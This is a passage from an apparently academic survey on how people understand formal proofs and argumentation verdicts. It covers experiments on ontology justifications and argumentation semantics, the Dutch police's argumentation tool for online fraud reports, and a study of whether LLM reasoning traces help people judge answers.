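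Some examples count against using depth to measure how hard a proof is to follow. Most people would probably see at once that Carla will miss the hearing, although the proof has depth 1. They might also see that everyone enters the museum free, because all four combinations are covered, although that proof has depth 2. Gentzen's system has a single rule for the argument about Carla, so the argument's depth partly depends on which rules D'Agostino and Modgil chose as basic.

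Depth 0 includes some steps that people may find hard, such as inferring "not φ" from "if φ then ψ" and "not ψ". Van Berkel and colleagues discuss a reasoner with too few resources for this step, in an example about whether the penguin Tweety flies. Their theorems allow for such a reasoner, but the depth scale has no level below 0 for it. Depth 0 also includes the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, which would confuse many readers. Like the 2010 transparency postulate, it sets no limit on length.

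Constructing an argument is also a different task from reading one. In a written-out proof, the program has already chosen which statement to assume true and then false, so the reader only has to follow the two cases. A deep proof with a clear layout might therefore be easier to check than a shallow one full of negations.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people arguments of different depths but with the same number of premises, steps and negations, on equally familiar subjects. If depth measures difficulty, errors and reading times should still rise with depth. Researchers would also need to compare different arguments at the same depth. If some arguments at depth 0 were harder than the one about Carla, a depth limit would exclude the wrong proofs. Besides finding conclusions, participants should check finished proofs for deliberate mistakes, since that is closer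 to what the recipient of an argument has to do.

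## Tests of whether people can follow formal proofs and verdicts

D'Agostino and Modgil did not test their depth measure on readers, but other researchers have shown formal proofs and verdicts to people in experiments. Some tested comprehension with questions that a person can answer reliably only after following the proof. Others measured preference by having people rank several presentations, or asked people to rate their own understanding. A reader can prefer a diagram without learning more from it, or call a proof easy without having understood it.

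### Why an ontology ruled out cell cultures

Much of the research on presenting proofs concerns ontologies, which are sets of statements, called axioms, that describe the terms of a subject so that a program can reason with them. When the program reaches a surprising conclusion, the usual explanation is a justification, a minimal set of axioms that entails the conclusion. A justification is therefore a premise-claim pair with minimal support. Horridge, Bail, Parsia and Sattler ran experiments on what makes justifications hard to understand. Other researchers have returned to proofs with intermediate steps.

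Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, took four medical and biological examples that earlier work had identified as challenging. One has five axioms:

- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

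These axioms imply that there are no cell cultures. Each looks reasonable on its own, and the list gives no hint of where the trouble lies. A short proof does:

1. Every cell culture contains an atom, because it is a material object.
2. It contains only cells, so it contains something that is both an atom and a cell.
3. Every cell is a compound, so that thing is both an atom and a compound.
4. Nothing is both, so there are no cell cultures.

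Step 2 makes the problem clear, since nobody believes that an atom is a cell. A reader who gets that far can see that the axioms use "contains" in two ways. The first axiom covers the cells in the dish, while the third also covers whatever is inside those cells.

Step 2 is also the kind of step that readers found hard. Many participants struggled when a proof in logical notation combined "some" with "only", but they did much better when the same kind of step was in words or when they met it a second time. Part of the difficulty is the logical meaning of "only". As Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues point out in *In the Head of the Beholder*, a statement that something has only Bs does not imply that it has any. For example, the statement that a couple has only children who play the violin is true if the couple has no children.

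As with the tenant's broken heating, the justification includes something the proof never uses. The first axiom also states that a cell culture contains a cell, but the longer version of the proof by Borgwardt and colleagues uses only the part that says "every cell culture contains only cells".

### Short proofs and long ones

Borgwardt and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each proof, both as a tree in logical notation and as text. In the cell culture example, the short version has five inferences and the long one has eleven, two of which establish only that whatever is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell. Sixteen students who knew some logic saw one example in each of the four forms and explained their thinking aloud on video.

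The students rated the short proofs as easier, whether they were trees or texts. At the end, they also ranked the four forms from easiest to hardest, with median ranks of 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for both the short text and the long tree, and 3.5 for the long text. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found reliable differences only between the long text and each of the two short forms. The rankings therefore count against long texts more than against long proofs in general. One student ranked the long text easiest, explaining that its redundancy helped to connect the pieces.

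These results are about perceived difficulty. A logic expert watched each video and scored the student's understanding from 1 to 3, but this was to check that students had followed the proofs at all, and the researchers do not compare the four forms on that score. Through this check, they excluded one other participant, who had called the proofs easy without understanding them.

Borgwardt and colleagues also shortened the proofs only mildly, removing trivial steps and merging easy ones, so their result gives no reason to remove the step about an atom that is a cell. Merging all the steps would have left only the justification, which they describe as a very short proof. They left bare justifications out of the experiment because they thought such hard examples needed more explanation. Alrabbaa and colleagues list the comparison between proofs and bare justifications as future work and expect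 it to show a larger effect than the choice between trees and text. The experiments in both papers therefore don't show how much a derivation helps a reader who already has the premises and the claim.

### Trees and text

Because the proofs were about familiar subjects, some students in the interviews objected to an axiom, such as "every vegetarian is a person" in a training example, and stopped thinking about how the conclusion followed. Alrabbaa and colleagues therefore used invented words in their next studies, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." They also moved the studies online and added questions with right and wrong answers.

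In the first online study, 101 people took a general reasoning test and worked on logic problems, including filling a gap in a proof tree. The order of the two tasks was random. Scores on the reasoning test accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on the logic problems. A designer can therefore expect the same proof to be much easier for some recipients than for others, even if none of them has studied logic.

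In the next study, 173 participants each saw four proofs, presented as a static tree, an interactive tree, a static text and an interactive text. The interactive tree at first showed only the conclusion, and readers clicked to open the statements behind it. The interactive text revealed one sentence at a time. Participants had to identify, for example, which statement could correctly replace a given step, or which parts of a summary were wrong.

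Neither the scores nor the difficulty ratings after each proof differed significantly between formats. But when participants ranked the formats at the end, they placed the interactive tree above both texts, and the fixed tree above the fixed text. This preference came largely from people who had done well on the reasoning test; the rest showed no significant preference. Racharak and Tojo chose trees partly for their layout. The rankings suggest that some readers would like that choice, but they don't show that trees improve understanding.

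Format could still matter, because a better format is unlikely to raise scores much if almost everyone finds the questions too hard. The average was 2.36 out of 12, and most participants had never worked with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not". A final study with 108 people used simpler proofs, replaced the invented words with letters and gave each person only one format, but the average was still only 2.30 out of 6. This time the reasoning test did not predict the scores, so the researchers dropped the planned comparison between people of different ability. They also doubt how hard some participants tried, because several finished the larger surveys in under 15 minutes, when the average was 44 minutes or more, and still passed the attention checks.

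### Feeling that one has understood

A study of mathematics students makes it easier to judge how far a self-report can replace a test. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis analysed responses from 146 second-year undergraduates who had read a version of Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that such a list exists, written in decimals, and constructs a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. This number is between 0 and 1 but cannot be on the list.

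The students first said how well they had understood the proof, and 79 chose "vaguely understood". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test and scored 5.76 on average. Finally, they had to summarise the proof in at most 40 words, and ten doctoral students judged which summary was better in each of 1,060 pairs.

Students who reported better understanding tended to score higher on the test (a correlation of 0.48) and write better summaries (0.37), but their self-reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in test scores. Test scores and summary quality were more strongly correlated with each other, at 0.62. Earlier research on the same proof had found a correlation of only 0.28 between these two measures, so measured comprehension can also depend on the task.

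Students who reported understanding the proof better were also somewhat more likely to describe it with words such as "ingenious" and "striking". Their test scores had almost no relation to these descriptions. An impressive proof may make readers overestimate how well they followed it, or confident readers may be more easily impressed. Either way, when designers ask users whether an explanation was clear, the answers may partly reflect how much the users admired it.

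Kinnear and Inglis told the students that the proof contained no mistakes. Someone who receives an argument has no such assurance, and a reader who can summarise a correct proof might still miss a wrong step in a faulty one.

### Whether people reach the formal verdict

A person may follow every argument in a dispute and still disagree with the system's verdict about which ones win. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) tested this in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*. They wrote eight short texts from formal arguments, two on each of four topics, and gave each of 161 people one text to read. In the first text on each topic, two speakers contradict each other and there is a reason to trust the second one more, so the formal system accepts the second speaker's claim. The other text adds an argument that leaves the dispute undecided.

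For example, a politician says independence will make the citizens of Region X poorer. A financial expert then presents a document showing that it will not. In the longer version, the debate moderator mentions more recent research that contradicts the document. Participants chose between the two speakers' positions or said they could not tell who was right. The table gives the share who chose the formal verdict.

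| Topic | Verdict for the second speaker | Undecided after the added argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

The formal verdict was the most common answer to seven of the eight texts. The exception was the longer romance text, where 48% sided with the first speaker and only 16% answered that they could not tell. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that people treat such a personal subject differently. But the added argument also had a different logical form in this text, so the experiment cannot show whether the subject or the logical form explains the result.

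People's prior knowledge affected their answers. The shorter texts about the weather and the used car have the same formal structure, but 45% could not decide about the weather, compared with 32% about the car. Most of the undecided readers of the weather text gave reasons specific to the subject, such as that weather forecasts are generally inaccurate. The formal version did not include that argument, so these readers were judging a different set of arguments from the system's.

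Some readers agreed with the formal system's verdict but not with the reason for it. In the shorter romance text, the system's verdict favours the second speaker because that speaker is more trustworthy, and 69% of readers also favoured that speaker. But when asked how far they agreed that this speaker was more trustworthy, readers gave a median answer of only 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 16 people read this text, so the exact percentages mean little, but the example shows why a matching answer is weak evidence that someone has followed the argument.

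### Whether readers see the same attacks

A verdict depends on which arguments attack which, and readers may not see the attacks the designer intended. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, studied this with two invented dialogues about flu vaccination. For each dialogue, they collected 40 sets of answers from people who had passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. Only about half of the entries they received passed these tests.

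The first dialogue starts with one person claiming that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The other replies that staff are often exposed to the virus, so shots would help them stay healthy. The first person says that the virus is only airborne and a mask is enough, and the other answers that it also spreads by touch. Finally, they disagree about whether the vaccine causes flu. After each step, participants said which statements were reasons for or against which others, and how strongly they agreed with each statement.

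At every step, half of the participants or fewer identified all the attacks the researchers had intended, and only 30% did so at the last step. Seven of the 40 identified them all at every step. Most participants noticed that the statements were connected but had trouble saying how. In the first exchange, 18 people saw the reply about exposure to the virus as a reason against the claim that staff do not need shots, and another 18 saw it as a reason for the claim. Polberg and Hunter attribute this split to initial confusion about the task, since most participants later classified the reply as an attack.

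Verheij's and Jeuris's users had difficulty entering the relations between statements. Polberg and Hunter's participants only had to recognise the relations in a finished dialogue, and many still found it hard. They also looked for relations that are not part of Dung's theory. In the most common answers, they counted the statement about touch as support for vaccinating staff, because it answers the objection about masks. If a display shows only attacks, readers have to work out this support.

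Participants drew on their own knowledge and did not always disclose it in the dialogue. A system cannot answer an objection that the recipient keeps private, however clearly it presents its arguments. Participants also did not necessarily change their minds when they learned something new and correct.

### Which standard matches people's judgments

Early experiments compared Dung's standards for accepting arguments on small debates. Suppose Ann and Bob each call the other a liar, both say that Carl is a liar, and Carl says that Dora is. Whether we believe Ann or Bob, Carl is discredited, and nobody else accuses Dora. Preferred semantics therefore accepts Dora's word, while the more cautious grounded semantics leaves all four undecided because each of them is accused. Rahwan and colleagues tested arguments with this structure in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation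 Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010) and found that preferred semantics predicted people's judgments better.

*Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) added a debate with a circle of three attacks. Suppose Ann accuses Bob, Bob accuses Eve, Eve accuses Ann, and all three accuse Carl, who accuses Dora. Under the preferred standard, nobody in the circle can answer the accusation against them without contradicting themselves, so all five stay undecided. The CF2 standard treats the circle as a unit and considers each way of believing as many of its members as possible without conflict, which here means believing one of the three at a time. Whichever one is believed accuses Carl, so CF2 rejects Carl and accepts Dora. In this study, CF2 predicted people's answers better than the preferred standard did, and both did better than the grounded standard.

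A larger study gave a different result. The technical report on Cramer and Guillaume's *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) describes 12 debates of three to eight arguments each, in which the inhabitants of an island with hidden treasure say where to dig and which other islanders not to trust. After three simple examples, 61 undergraduates saw each debate as text and as a graph showing which arguments attack which. They marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed their answers in groups of about three, and then answered again on their own.

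The table shows how often six standards predicted the final answers. An argument counts as accepted if it belongs to every position that the standard selects, rejected if every such position attacks it, and undecided otherwise. Stage2 divides debates as CF2 does but applies stage semantics within each part.

| Standard | All 61 students | 27 students who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
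| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Stage2 | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.0% |

The grounded standard now did as well as CF2, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the standard leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who always ticked "undecided" would match it on 80% of them. Cramer and Guillaume think that many students simply chose "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. They tentatively suggest that the longer debates and the fictional setting encouraged this, which would explain the conflict with their earlier result. One of the training examples may also have contributed, since it taught students to mark two islanders who accuse each other as undecided.

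The right-hand column of the table covers 27 students. It leaves out 12 whose answers were often inconsistent and 22 who were consistent but never made a well-founded departure from the grounded standard. CF2 was clearly the best predictor of the 27 students' answers. The comparison with the grounded standard is partly circular, because the researchers selected these students for departing from it, but CF2 also predicted their answers better than the other four standards did. Some of the other standards did better than CF2 on two arguments in a debate with a circle of six, so none of the six standards matched the students' answers throughout.

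A better measure of understanding in the study is how often the students' answers followed the basic rules that all six standards share: accept an argument if you reject all its attackers, reject it if you accept any attacker, and don't accept it if an attacker is undecided. They did so 86.7% of the time. Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017) argue in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* that people need significant training to use argument graphs, and recommend ordinary language instead. The island study suggests that a few examples may be enough for small graphs accompanied by text. But the students also had help from their peers, and nobody tested them on the text or the graph alone.

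These students did much better than the readers of the vaccination dialogue, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. On the island, every attack was an explicit accusation, shown as an arrow in the graph, whereas readers of the dialogue had to find the attacks themselves. Applying the rules for accepting arguments may therefore be easier than recognising a counterargument in ordinary conversation.

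### What people do and what they should do

CF2 predicted people's judgments better than several more established standards, but this does not make it a better standard for a system. Cramer and Guillaume acknowledge that CF2 violates closure under strict rules in ASPIC+, so a system using it could accept some statements without accepting what strictly follows from them. If people also judge arguments this way, a designer may not want the program to copy them.

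In *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, a critique directed partly at Polberg and Hunter, Prakken argues that a mismatch between experimental results and a theory of rational argumentation cannot by itself show that the theory is wrong, because the theory is about how people should argue. People make mistakes, and they may also add information of their own. For example, the readers who distrusted all weather forecasts may have applied the formal pattern of reasoning correctly to an extra premise rather than rejecting it. Prakken does not think that asking experts would settle the matter, because their training in formal theories biases them, and teaching lay people the patterns first would introduce the same bias.

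Prakken allows experiments a narrower role. A theory can guide people only if they can apply its concepts, so researchers can test whether people find those concepts natural. Polberg and Hunter conclude that their results favour recording support as well as attack between arguments. Prakken replies that they compared this approach only with one that records attacks alone. Systems such as ASPIC+ also represent support inside an argument, between its premises and its conclusion, but the experiment did not include that option. It also mixed complete arguments with bare claims. For example, "Hospital staff members do not need to receive flu shots" gives no reason, while the reply to it has a premise and a conclusion.

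Prakken's objection is a defence of the formal standards, but not of the claim that people can understand their verdicts. A proof about a semantics cannot establish whether a recipient can follow an explanation, because that depends on the recipient. If half the readers mistake an attack for support, the system has failed to communicate that attack to them, even if its verdict is correct.

The experiments on verdicts provide only indirect evidence of this kind of understanding, because participants gave their own judgments. The researchers did not show them a system's verdict and ask why the system had reached it, or which argument would have to fail for it to change. A student who ticked "undecided" throughout the island debates would have agreed with the grounded standard most of the time but could not have answered either question. Someone who disagreed with a verdict might have answered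 both, and would have been better able to contest it.

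## The Dutch police system for online fraud reports

In the Netherlands, people who suspect that an online seller has cheated them can consult an argumentation system on the police website before they file a report. The system came from a project described by Bex, Peters and Testerink, which began when Dutch citizens could report only a few types of crime online, including trade fraud such as fake web shops and dishonest second-hand sellers. When the police launched the system in September 2019, they were receiving 42,000 trade fraud reports a year. Officers found no criminal offence in about 10,000 of them, according to *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, a Security Management news item on the launch.

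The tool is still in use, according to its public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, last updated in November 2025. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a doctoral thesis partly funded by the police, gives the fullest account of how the tool works and reports more than 300,000 uses. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), Odekerken describes related police tools, including one that checks suspicious web shops and another, still being designed, that helps officers choose between more than 600 types of crime.

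The developers first tried using machine learning to predict the advice directly from the text of a report. The results were poor because the predictions did not account for missing information, and the advice was hard to explain. Good training data was also scarce because busy analysts had often not asked all the relevant questions. An argumentation system needed no training data, and its rules could show which facts were still missing.

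### From a written report to advice

The citizen first describes what happened. In Odekerken's invented example, a buyer agrees that a seller in Aberdeen will send him a PlayStation, and after two weeks nothing has arrived. The buyer forgets to mention whether he paid. The program searches the text for word patterns that indicate basic facts, such as "the complainant paid" or "the product was not delivered", and displays the facts it found so that the citizen can correct them. Every later step relies on these facts, so if the program misread the report and nobody noticed, it could explain its reasoning faithfully and still be wrong about the case.

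The program applies 43 ASPIC+ rules to these facts. The developers wrote the rules with police specialists and the Dutch public prosecution service. The top rule is based on Article 326 of the criminal code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Other rules connect these legal terms to 15 facts that are concrete enough to ask a citizen about. The program uses the rules and facts to build arguments for and against fraud, and for seven possible follow-up actions, including accepting the report, consulting a human expert, treating the matter as a civil dispute and rejecting the report. It evaluates the arguments using grounded semantics, a cautious standard for accepting arguments.

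The specialists found the rules for fraud fairly easy to state, but they had trouble deciding where a counterargument should apply. For example, the police don't accept a fraud report until five days after the promised delivery date. The police later decided to accept reports of attempted fraud too, in which the buyer became suspicious in time and never paid, and the specialists found it hard to say whether the five-day rule should also block those reports. The developers built a screen that showed how adding or removing a fact changed the verdicts, and asked the specialists to judge many sample cases. Earlier experiments had found that lay readers often miss or misread attacks between arguments, and the specialists struggled with a similar problem even though they knew the subject well.

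### When the program can stop asking

The program has to determine when it has enough information to give advice. Odekerken calls a claim stable if its status would stay the same however the open questions were answered. A question is relevant to an unstable claim if the answer could help make the claim stable. The program asks the relevant question with the highest priority, adds the answer to the facts and checks for stability again. Once all seven follow-up actions are stable, it gives its advice.

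A small case shows how this works. Ann has waited three months for a package and hasn't told the police whether she paid. Borg and Bex have published a simplified set of rules inspired by the law, and six of its consequences matter here:

- If nothing arrived and the seller gave no contact details, the package will usually never arrive.
- The same is true if the seller gave false contact details.
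- If nothing arrived but the contact details are genuine, the package may still arrive.
- If the buyer paid, nothing arrived and the package will never arrive, it is usually fraud.
- If the buyer paid and the package may still arrive, it is usually not fraud.
- If the buyer did not pay, it is usually not fraud.

The table shows every way in which Ann's case could turn out.

| Did Ann pay? | Seller's contact details | Can the system accept the claim of fraud? |
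|---|---|---|
| No | None, false or genuine | No |
| Yes | None | Yes |
| Yes | False | Yes |
| Yes | Genuine | No |

At the start, the claim of fraud is not stable, because Ann's answers could lead to either result. If she did not pay, only the first row remains and the program can stop. If she did pay, it has to ask whether the seller gave any contact details. If the seller gave none, the claim is stable and the program accepts it. Otherwise it also has to ask whether the details were false.

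A verdict can be stable before the reason for it is known. Suppose the program had first asked about the contact details, and they were genuine. It would then reject the claim of fraud whether or not Ann had paid, so it could stop asking questions. But this would leave open whether Ann had lost no money or had paid for a package that might still come, and she may need different advice in each case. The real system has to settle all seven follow-up actions, so it might still ask about payment.

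Designers also have to exclude combinations of answers that make no sense. Under another of Borg and Bex's rules, there is usually no fraud if the buyer paid and the product does not seem fake. If a program recorded "not fake" for a package that never came, this rule would produce an argument in the seller's favour. The police system prevents some of these problems by treating certain answers as incompatible. For example, someone who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery. Without such restrictions, 15 questions that can each be answered yes, no or not at all would allow 3<sup>15</sup> = 14,348,907 different sets of facts. The restrictions reduce this to 5,443,200.

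The program uses a faster method than going through all of these each time. This method may fail to detect that a claim is stable, in which case the citizen answers an unnecessary question, but it never classifies an unstable claim as stable. In Odekerken's tests it took 1.7 milliseconds on average.

Stability covers only the questions the designers included. In another of Odekerken's examples, John has paid for a bike that has not arrived, and a police officer remarks that the postal company is on strike. If the system had no question about strikes, it could reach a stable verdict of fraud that the officer would immediately reverse. The unmentioned fork in the lasagna example caused the same kind of mistake.

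### Selecting an explanation

Suppose Ann paid, nothing arrived and the seller gave no contact details. These three premises support the only argument for fraud, and nothing attacks it. Borg and Bex's basic explanation of why a system accepts an argument is the set of arguments that defend it, which is empty here. They recommend that designers add a message for such cases, such as "there was no conflict". A system can also answer with the premises, which is more useful to Ann.

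Now add an objection and two replies. An analyst points out that postal workers are on strike, so the delay does not show that the package will never arrive. One reply is that the seller used a private courier whose staff are working. The other is that the seller used this courier and the courier has no record of the package. Borg and Bex define three ways to select from the arguments behind a verdict:

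- A set of arguments is **sufficient** for accepting an argument if its members don't attack each other and they defend both that argument and themselves against every attacker.
- An argument is **necessary** if no admissible set contains the accepted argument without it.
- An explanation is **minimal** if no alternative has fewer elements. Under a weaker test, it is minimal if no alternative consists of only some of its elements.

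A minimal explanation is one of the complete lists of defenders, and there is one list for each position that the standard selects. Ann's case has only one such position, which contains both replies, so the minimal explanation contains both too. A minimally sufficient explanation can omit one of them. Borg and Bex also apply the definitions to premises, and the result is different because the replies share the premise about the courier.

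| Explanation | What it includes besides Ann's own argument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Both replies | That either reply would be enough |
| Minimally sufficient | One reply | The other reply |
| Necessary arguments | Nothing | How the system answered the objection |
| Necessary premises | The seller used a private courier | Why the courier matters |

None of these explanations mentions the strike, because they include an argument's defenders but not its attackers. A reader would see a remark about a courier without the objection that prompted it.

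For rejected arguments, the definitions do identify the attackers. An attacker is necessary for the rejection if the system would accept the argument without it. The objection about the strike was necessary until someone replied to it, so an explanation based on necessity would have shown Ann exactly what she had to refute. If there were two independent objections, each would be sufficient for the rejection but neither would be necessary. Someone told about only one could refute it and still have their argument rejected.

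Borg and Bex test their definitions on a harder problem, in which the system has every possible answer and its opposite at once. This produces 20 arguments and 35 preferred positions, of which 10 support fraud and 25 support the opposite. A list of them would tell a citizen little. Necessity reduces the case for fraud to one fact, that the buyer paid. Minimal sufficiency, measured by the number of premises, gives two scenarios. In one, the buyer paid and received a fake. In the other, the buyer paid, received nothing and had no contact details for the seller. The shortest explanation is a poor guide to legal importance, because it leaves out sellers who give false contact details, one of the methods of fraud named in Article 326. That argument needs four premises instead of three.

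The police tool uses a simpler method to explain advice not to file a report, which is the advice that most needs explaining. The developers calculated the smallest sets of answers that make rejection stable and, because there were few, wrote an explanation for each by hand. The program shows the first explanation that matches the citizen's answers, for example that this is probably not fraud because the citizen tried to buy from a trusted web shop. This is close to a minimally sufficient explanation in terms of premises, and it has the same weakness that the citizen sees only one reason when two apply.

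### Trust in the advice

Esther Nieuwenhuizen, Albert Meijer, Floris Bex and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen built a mock version of the police tool and used it in two representative survey experiments to test whether explanations make citizens trust such advice (*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, 2025). *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design, in which the researchers gave all participants the same recommendation, varied the explanation at random, and then let them choose whether to file a report.

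The first experiment, with 717 participants, compared procedural explanations of how the system reaches its advice, explanations of the reasons for the advice, and a combination of the two. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, examined explanations that tell people what to do to get the outcome they want. The researchers conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust. They suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

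If that is right, higher trust is poor evidence of understanding. Explanations of how the tool processes reports increased trust too, even though they don't tell people why it advised against filing their report and so don't let them check the advice. Everyone received the same recommendation, so the experiments could not show whether explanations help people distinguish good advice from bad. To test this, researchers could give some participants advice based on a claim that contradicts their story, such as that they never paid. If an explanation improves understanding, these participants should follow the advice less often when they can see the reason for it.

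The findings still had practical value for the police. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021), a page about the wider research project, says that the results of its first study on explanations for the reporting tool were used directly. A person who distrusts sound advice may waste time on a report that leads nowhere, but greater trust could stop a victim from reporting a crime if the advice is wrong.

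Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system, with or without explanations. The explanations had no effect on trust, and officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own judgment. Officers who do this gain little from the system, which is most useful when its recommendations reflect something they missed. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) sets a better goal than trust, which is for officers to neither stubbornly reject AI recommendations nor complacently accept them.

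### What each recipient can challenge

In *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, Borg and Bex (2021) distinguish users, who need to understand, trust and validate a system, from experts, who need to verify that it works as intended. The fraud tool's explanations have at least four kinds of recipient, and what helps one may be of little use to another.

A citizen needs to know which of their answers led to the advice and what they can do next. They can correct the facts that the program took from their text. They can also ignore the advice. The Algorithm Register states that anyone can still file a report and that the police process every report whatever the tool advised. The police asked TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study whether people could understand and use the tool, and followed its recommendations on language and design. But citizens can't easily challenge a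 premise they did not supply. For example, someone who reads that a shop is trusted doesn't learn why. Shops can get onto the trusted list after police analysts check them using the web shop tool, so the evidence is in another system.

A police analyst needs the facts of the case, the arguments on both sides and any information that could still change the result. Borg and Bex suggest that analysts could work with short labels for arguments, since they know what the labels stand for. The web shop tool may conclude that a shop is misusing a trustmark because it found the logo on the site but the trustmark company has no record of the shop. An analyst who looks at the image and sees that it isn't a trustmark can overrule the finding that the logo is there, and the argument fails. The tool also shows which facts would change its advice if they turned out to be different. Odekerken wants analysts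 to investigate these facts themselves, because people who rely too much on a classifier stop noticing its mistakes.

A court needs evidence to decide whether a seller committed fraud, but the intake tool treats the citizen's confirmed answers as true without assessing any evidence. A defence lawyer could dispute those answers or argue that a rule misstates Article 326. To challenge a rule, the lawyer would need to see the rule and its source, which a list of the citizen's answers would not provide. The source matters because the rules mix law with police policy. For instance, the five-day waiting period comes from a police directive. According to the register, the tool can explain which legal rules led to a question.

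An auditor has to look beyond single cases and would need the system's 43 rules, their legal sources and a record of changes. The register refers readers to Odekerken's thesis for a "proof of correctness", but the proofs concern the algorithms and can't establish that the rules express the law correctly. The register's impact assessment field is blank, although the entry states that the tool collects no new data.

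The auditor would also need better evidence of how often the advice is wrong. Human analysts usually judge submitted reports without relying on the tool's advice, and they agree with it in about 85% of cases. Some disagreements arise because the analyst has newer information, for example that the police have since classified the shop as fraudulent. But this figure covers only submitted reports, so it leaves out everyone who followed advice not to file, whether that advice was right or wrong. The average user rating of 4.3 out of 5 doesn't supply the missing evidence, because users were polled immediately after using the tool, when few could have known whether its advice was right. The auditor could contact a sample of people who left without filing and ask an analyst to review their cases.

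## AI-written reasoning shown to human checkers

The Dutch police tool explains its advice with rules that specialists wrote in advance. A large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can answer questions on almost any subject without such rules, and it can write out steps that seem to lead to the answer. Many models now produce a long series of these steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Nothing guarantees that each step follows from earlier ones or that the answer depends on the steps, even though a trace looks like a derivation.

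### The false-trust experiment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such texts help people judge answers that they can't easily work out themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering students. Most participants probably knew enough science to read an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

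The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer only.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model. This is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- The answer with reasons why it is correct.
- The answer with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

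A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the reasons in the last two conditions after R1 had already given its answer.

Palod and colleagues measure false trust as the share of answers judged correct that were actually wrong. This measure also counts wrong answers that people accepted without any explanation. Since half the answers were wrong, someone who tossed a coin would score about 50% on both accuracy and false trust.

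| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People misjudged two answers in five even in the two best conditions. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read the full trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Those who read reasons for and against the answer accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones.

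Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided reasons persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and only the one-sided reasons led people to accept more wrong answers. The summary also improved judgments of both right and wrong answers, though less than the two-sided reasons did.

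The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. With about 100 wrong answers per condition, chance could easily produce the gap between 54.2% and 46.9%, and the paper gives no significance tests with these results. The accuracy figures differ by up to 1.3 points from those the acceptance rates imply, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

### Familiarity and the feeling of being helped

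Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table lists accuracy first and false trust second.

| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
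| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Reasons for | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Reasons for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

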